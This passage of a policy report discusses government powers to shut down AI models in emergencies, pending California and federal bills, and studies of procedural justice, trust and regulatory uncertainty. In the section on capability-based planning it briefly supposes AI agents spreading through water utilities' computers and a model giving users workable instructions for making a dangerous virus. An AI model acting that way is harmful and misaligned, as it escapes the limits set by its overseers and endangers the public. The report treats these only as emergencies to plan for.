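### Planning without predicting the emergency

China deals with AI incidents partly through its general emergency management system. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan issued in 2025 mentions AI safety. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues consider how developers' safety policies could support this kind of preparation.

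California's proposal fits the first three phases well. Developers would prepare by testing their shutdown plans, incident reports and evaluators would provide warnings, and the shutdown order would be the response. The proposal is less developed on recovery. The inquiry should help the state learn from an incident, but a hospital or ambulance service that lost a model would also need a substitute, and someone would have to decide which users got their service back first.

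Chinese law also requires officials to match their measures to the danger and, if several would work, to choose one that protects people's rights and interests as far as possible. This closely resembles California's requirement of the least restrictive measure. But it gives developers less protection, because a Chinese developer is much less likely to persuade an independent court to overrule the government. The requirement may still help conscientious officials avoid an excessive response.

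The four phases describe when to act, but not which emergencies to prepare for. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, in which planners list what responders must be able to do in many different crises instead of trying to predict each one. Defence planners use this approach when they do not know whom they will have to fight.

Very different AI emergencies would require officials to do some of the same things. If agents spread through the computers of water utilities, or a model gave thousands of users workable instructions for making a dangerous virus, officials would have to reach the developer at any hour, check whether its account was true, restrict some of the model's functions and warn the public. Detailed plans for the two events would otherwise have little in common. Officials who can do these things will also be better prepared for an emergency that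 neither plan describes.

A government can also test these abilities in exercises, for example by calling every large developer on a Sunday night and measuring how long each takes to disable a test model. It could then set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, without knowing what the next emergency will be.

Capability-based planning can give officials the means to disable a model in ten minutes, but it does not settle when they may do so. If shutdown is easy, they could be tempted to use the power too readily. Planners must also decide which abilities are worth funding, which requires some guesses about future crises.

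### The bills in Sacramento

In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported that he feared waiting for the next administration would delay the legislation by five or six months. On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney had proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

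Newsom also planned to issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could begin administrative work before the laws passed. An executive order cannot give officials the power to shut down a private company's model, and California had no such power as of early December 2026.

Passage before the end of the year was unlikely. Legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that all unfinished bills had lapsed on 30 November. The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and adjourn until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Wiblin noticed that he did not mention the cap on automated AI research.

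The legislature has three routes, which differ in how many votes they need and how soon a law would apply.

| Route | Votes needed in each house | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | 1 January 2028 |
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds | On the day the governor signs it |
| Bill passed in a special session | Simple majority | About three months after the session ends |

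A law passed in a special session can take effect immediately, as CalMatters reported, but under the state constitution only if it is also an urgency measure. If a special session ended on 31 March 2027, a law passed by simple majority would take effect around the end of June, six months earlier than one passed in a regular session. Democrats hold more than the two-thirds of seats in each house needed to pass an urgency bill, but its supporters might have to weaken it to keep nearly all of those votes.

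California voters could also create such a power by ballot measure. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* describes a proposed measure for a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in an AI system's capabilities. A permanent commission could build expertise between emergencies, which would be harder for officials who deal with AI only when something has gone wrong.

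### Proposals in Congress

A federal bill from July 2026 would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another measure, the SAFE AI Act.

According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a third measure, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. These changes would give the government better evidence in an emergency but would not by themselves authorize it to stop a model. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, went further and called for government authority to halt the deployment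 of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump opposes most new restrictions on AI and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. Democrats will have 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need 31 more votes in a full House and 11 more in a full Senate. California's legislature and incoming governor broadly agree, so the state will probably act first.

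A federal law could still override California's. Trahan's revised bill would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a stricter California shutdown law could survive. But if Congress also created a federal shutdown power, the two governments could give the same developer different orders. In the water-utility example, California might let the hospitals' agents keep running while a federal official ordered the developer to disable every agent. The developer would have to obey the broader order, and the hospitals would lose their service.

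## What experiments show about rules and trust in authorities

Supporters of published rules often claim that such rules make people trust the authorities that apply them. Researchers have tested parts of this claim in studies of traffic police, courts, health officials and algorithms, but these studies did not cover the bodies that oversee AI developers.

People use the word "trust" for at least three beliefs about an authority: that it is competent, that it has a right to be obeyed, and that they can predict what it will do. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. A company's lawyers may be almost certain that an agency will approve every application, and consider it incompetent for that reason. Obedience is poor evidence of any of these beliefs. For example, Anthropic took two models offline within hours of the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 while disputing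 the grounds for it.

It also matters whose trust is at stake. Most people know an AI regulator only from the news, while regulated companies deal with it repeatedly and plan their investments around its decisions. The regulator's staff have to apply its rules, and they can resist a rule they resent.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

According to procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the authority reached it fairly. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and Mentovich (2023) distinguish fair decision-making from fair treatment. An authority decides fairly if it listens to people before deciding, follows understandable rules, applies them neutrally and consistently, and explains the result. It treats people fairly if it is polite, respects their rights and takes their concerns seriously.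 Fair procedures are supposed to create legitimacy, which Tyler and Mentovich define as a felt obligation to obey combined with trust in the authority.

A legitimate authority needs less enforcement. Tyler (2003) argued in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law* that police can compel obedience through force or threats, but that people are more likely to keep following rules over time if they accept the decisions behind them.

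Written rules should help with consistency, neutrality and explanation, but an early survey suggests that people notice some of these qualities much more than others. In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler analysed interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and estimated how strongly each feature of the encounter predicted whether they thought the procedure was fair. The authority's effort to be fair had the largest standardised weight (0.30), followed by its honesty (0.23). The quality of the decision and the chance to present one's case each had a weight of 0.17, while consistency with past experience, expectations or other people's treatment had a weight of only 0.04.

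Earlier studies had found that consistency was the main criterion. One plausible reason for the difference is that someone who has dealt with the police only once has little to compare the encounter with. In the same survey, 78% of respondents said the procedures in their own case were very or somewhat fair, while 79% believed that the authorities generally treated people unequally. An authority can therefore seem fair to most of the people it deals with and still apply its rules unevenly.

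*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* similarly found that the legitimacy of courts depended more on whether the public thought judges were trustworthy and concerned about people than on whether their decisions seemed neutral. Companies can notice inconsistency more easily than the public because their lawyers can compare published decisions.

Surveys like these don't establish the direction of causation. A driver who liked the officer may rate everything about the stop favorably, including its fairness. To find out whether fair procedure itself changes people's views, researchers have to assign it to people at random.

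### Two experiments at the roadside

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, reported the first randomised field trial of this kind. Police in Queensland, Australia, regularly stop drivers at roadblocks for random breath tests. The researchers assigned 30 roadblocks to the usual procedure and 30 to a longer script. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why police worried about drunk driving, asked for suggestions and thanked the drivers. A supervisor checked that officers covered every part of it.

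*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes a Scottish adaptation of the Australian trial, run during a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. The researchers expected to repeat the Australian gains. Officers objected to a word-for-word script, so the researchers gave them a list of key messages and a leaflet for drivers.

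| | Queensland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers randomised | 60 roadblocks | 20 road policing units, in matched pairs |
| Ordinary stop | Brief and uniform, with prescribed wording | Varied and conversational |
| Questionnaires returned | 2,762 of 21,000 (13%) | 816 of 12,431 (7%) |
| Drivers' views of the stop | Fairer and more satisfactory than in the control group | Less fair and less satisfactory, relative to the control group |

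The Queensland effects were real but small. Satisfaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations and self-reported compliance by 0.07. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than a random driver who did not about 55% of the time, and would report more compliance about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With the script, 17.4% of drivers said the stop had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% without it, but CrimeSolutions points out that the question did not distinguish between views that improved and views that worsened.

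In Scotland, opinions improved during the campaign where officers carried on as usual, but not where they used the new messages. The gap was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. MacQueen and Bradford found no significant effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy. All seven of their estimates were negative, which they took as further support for a harmful effect. But the same drivers answered all the questions, so a driver annoyed by a stop would probably have lowered several estimates at once. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, in which case all seven would be negative by chance only once in 128 trials.

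Low response rates are a problem in both trials. Drivers who found the longer encounter irritating may have thrown the questionnaire away, which would make the script look better than it was. A later analysis of the Queensland data found that moderate bias of this kind would not overturn the results.

### Why the Scottish trial went wrong

Queensland's police added courtesy and explanation to a stop that had taken half a minute or less and already followed set wording, whereas many Scottish officers were already explaining themselves and putting drivers at ease in their own words. At least 80% of drivers there gave favorable answers to each question about the stop, which left little room for improvement. The messages may also have made stops longer or officers sound mechanical. MacQueen and Bradford had no data on how long the stops lasted, so they could not test whether the messages had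 lengthened them.

MacQueen and Bradford (2017) then interviewed officers from the units that had used the messages. In *Where did it all go wrong?*, they found that the purpose of the trial had been lost as instructions passed down the hierarchy. Nine of the ten units had been told to deliver a script, with no further explanation. Some officers took it as a criticism of how they treated the public. One summed up the reaction as "Who do they think they are? Telling us how to speak to people." Some tried the script but soon went back to their own approach.

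The timing made matters worse because Scotland had merged eight regional police forces into one in April 2013, and officers described new targets that counted tickets but not warnings. They already suspected their managers of imposing changes without listening, and the trial looked like another example. The researchers had in effect asked officers to give drivers the kind of explanation that the officers had not received themselves.

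If officers had ignored the messages, drivers in the two groups should have given similar answers. MacQueen and Bradford therefore suggest that resentment affected how officers spoke to drivers. This is plausible, but the interviews took place after the trial and included only officers who had been asked to use the messages. Officers in the comparison group had gone through the same merger, and nobody measured whether they were less resentful.

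Another trial suggests that training can work where a memo fails. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales et al., 2025) reports that procedural justice training, randomly assigned among 1,854 Mexico City officers, led to improvements on every measure of the model. Mexico City and Scotland differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that training explains the different results, but officers who learn the reasons for a procedure are less likely to see it as an insult.

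### Publishing procedures and reasons

Most people will never meet an AI regulator, so experiments in which participants read about a decision are closer to their situation than studies of traffic stops. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave participants descriptions of how representatives made decisions in schools. Openness could increase legitimacy, but decision-makers could get much of the same increase by meeting behind closed doors and carefully justifying the decision afterwards. Open meetings increased legitimacy more than this only when participants read about discussions close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

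This is encouraging for emergency powers, because officials can seldom make an urgent decision in public but can publish their reasons afterward. In another experiment, de Fine Licht found that transparency helped less when a decision involved trade-offs with human life and well-being. A published rule to shut down a model at a 1% probability of catastrophe reveals such a trade-off. Some people would object to any number, and an official who kept the threshold secret would avoid their anger, but the secrecy wouldn't improve the decision.

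Explanations seem to build more trust than access to documents does. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), using two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, in which an algorithm contributed to the decision. Telling people why the algorithm reached its result raised trust more than telling them that outsiders could inspect it. Some of the added trust extended to the human official, but the effects differed between the two cases. Similarly, a developer that publishes a 200-page safety report may gain less public trust than one that explains a single decision in two clear paragraphs, though experts need the long report to check the decision.

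In an earlier experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) found that transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in government. Learning how an organisation works may lead people to dislike it.

People can even trust an authority more while agreeing with it less. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different messages about a COVID-19 vaccine. Messages that were open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vaguely reassuring messages lowered trust and did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. Similarly, an AI developer that admits it cannot rule out a dangerous capability might lose some customers but give people more reason to believe its next announcement.

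### What uncertainty costs companies

Regulated companies care less than drivers do about whether an official was polite. They need to know what the rules will be when they finish building a data center or training a model. Uncertainty about this can delay investment even if the expected rules are no stricter.

Suppose a company is considering a project that costs 100. The project will earn 130 if regulators choose a lenient rule and 80 if they choose a strict one, and each is equally likely. Investing now has an expected profit of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20, or 5. If the company waits a year, it loses 4 of the profit to delay but can abandon the project if the rule turns out to be strict. Waiting has an expected profit of 0.5 × 26, or 13, so the company waits. If regulators announced a lenient rule at the outset, the company would invest a year sooner. For the same reason, a company may postpone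 expensive safeguards until it knows which ones the law will require.

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis tracked policy uncertainty in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016) by counting newspaper articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Federal Reserve". When their index rose, American companies that depended heavily on government spending invested less than companies that did not. Across the economy, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall of about 6% in investment.

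The national figure cannot show that uncertainty caused the fall. A recession could have caused both by frightening companies and making governments argue about policy. The comparison between companies is stronger evidence because a recession affects all of them, although spending cuts unrelated to uncertainty may also hurt those that sell to the government.

Trade policy provides clearer evidence. Until 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods. It then made them permanent, which removed the threat of a large increase but hardly changed the tariffs companies paid. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão (2017) estimated that the reduced uncertainty explained about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005. Their estimate depends on an economic model, but it supports the view that a threat can change what companies do even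 if nobody carries it out. AI developers now face such a threat from Commerce Department letters.

None of these studies shows that regulators should always prefer certainty. A rule that reliably lets dangerous models through would also encourage investment.

### Trust under COVID-19 restrictions

The pandemic allowed researchers to study emergency orders that affected almost everyone. Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) compared people in 15 western European countries who answered a survey just before a lockdown with others who answered just after one. Trust in government was higher after the lockdown. But Dominik Schraff (2021) found in Dutch data that trust rose with the number of infections rather than because of the lockdown itself. If he is right, frightened people support whoever is in charge, and a rise in an official's popularity after an AI shutdown would not necessarily mean that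 the public approves of the order.

An end date can help or harm cooperation, depending on whether officials keep to it. In March 2020, Guglielmo Briscese and colleagues asked 894 people in Italy how they would respond if the government extended its COVID-19 restrictions. People were less willing to keep isolating themselves if the extension was longer than they had expected, though the study measured intentions rather than conduct. A sunset clause is still a useful check on officials, but one that everyone knows they will renew may reduce cooperation more than a realistic date would.

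On 22 May 2020, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had broken England's lockdown rules by driving about 260 miles from London to Durham. The prime minister kept him in his job. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues (2020), who were surveying tens of thousands of people throughout this period, found that confidence in the government fell in England immediately after the news. People in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own governments, showed no comparable drop. They faced the same virus at the same time, which makes it more likely that the news caused the fall in England.

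A developer's chief executive who exempts a favorite project from a pause could do similar damage, particularly among employees, who would hear about it first.

Tyler and Mentovich cite Australian research in which feeling a duty to support the authorities predicted compliance with the restrictions better than self-interest or worry about health did. But people reported their own compliance, and such reports can be badly wrong. When Tyler's team asked 1,575 Chicago residents whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from a shop without paying, all of them answered "never".

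### How far the findings apply to AI oversight

The findings from the Scottish interviews probably transfer best to AI oversight, because every oversight body depends on its staff. California's proposed evaluators and the engineers who answer OpenAI's 30-minute alerts are also experienced, and may take a detailed procedure as a sign that nobody trusts their judgment. They are less likely to work around it if they know the reasons for it and helped write it. The steps for the few minutes after an alarm still have to be fixed in advance, but staff can be free to explain them in their own words.

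The effects on the public are less certain. A driver meets an officer face to face and soon goes home, but an AI shutdown could leave a small business without a product for weeks, and courtesy will not compensate for that. People may also react differently to authorities they regard as foreign. In an experiment that Tyler and Mentovich describe, an experimenter treated students at the University of California, Berkeley, disrespectfully while wearing a sweater from either Berkeley or Stanford, a rival university. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was from Berkeley. Fair procedure may therefore do less to persuade a Chinese developer to obey an Italian regulator, or a European hospital to accept an order from the US government, than it would if the authority were domestic.

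Yuval Feldman and Tyler (2010) found that fair workplace procedures had a stronger effect on employees' attitudes and conduct when the government required them than when employers adopted them voluntarily. Employees may have believed that an employer could drop a voluntary procedure when it became inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The finding gives some support to laws that make safety frameworks mandatory.

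Public confidence in AI oversight is low. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop and use it responsibly. The survey does not show what would change their minds, but an experiment could test this by describing the same shutdown to everyone and varying only whether the official gave reasons, set an end date or had treated a rival company the same way.

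### Evidence that trust is deserved

Fair treatment can make people believe that someone is competent without having seen evidence of it. Tyler and Mentovich report that patients who thought their doctor behaved fairly were more likely to believe the doctor had a competent treatment plan. In another study, people preferred health plans with a wide choice of doctors even when those plans offered a shorter average life expectancy. An AI regulator that listens politely and explains itself well might be popular until the first disaster, even if it misses most dangerous models.

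A record without disasters does not prove much about whether a regulator works. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance each year without oversight, a useless regulator still has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of five years with no catastrophe.

Hidden tests are more informative. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Few passengers could have guessed this from how the screeners treated them. Somebody could test an AI evaluator in the same way by planting serious faults in some of the models or safety reports it receives. If five faults are planted, an evaluator that finds only half of such faults has a 1 in 32 chance of finding them all, so even a small test can expose a weak evaluator. The test should include sound models too, because otherwise an evaluator that rejects everything would pass.

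A similar test could measure predictability. Outside lawyers could use a regulator's published rules to forecast its decisions before it announces them. If the regulator approves 90% of applications and the lawyers are right no more than 90% of the time, they may have learned little from the rules beyond the fact that it usually approves.

Kun adds that accountability should change future conduct as well as punish past mistakes, so a forum's judgment or sanction should lead to updates in the AI system. He relies partly on Ojewale and colleagues' review of 435 auditing tools, which divides an audit into seven stages, from discovering possible harms to campaigning for change, but includes no separate stage for making the changes. An overseer that wants to deserve trust could publish how many of its findings led a developer to fix something, how long the fixes took, and whether the same fault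 came back.
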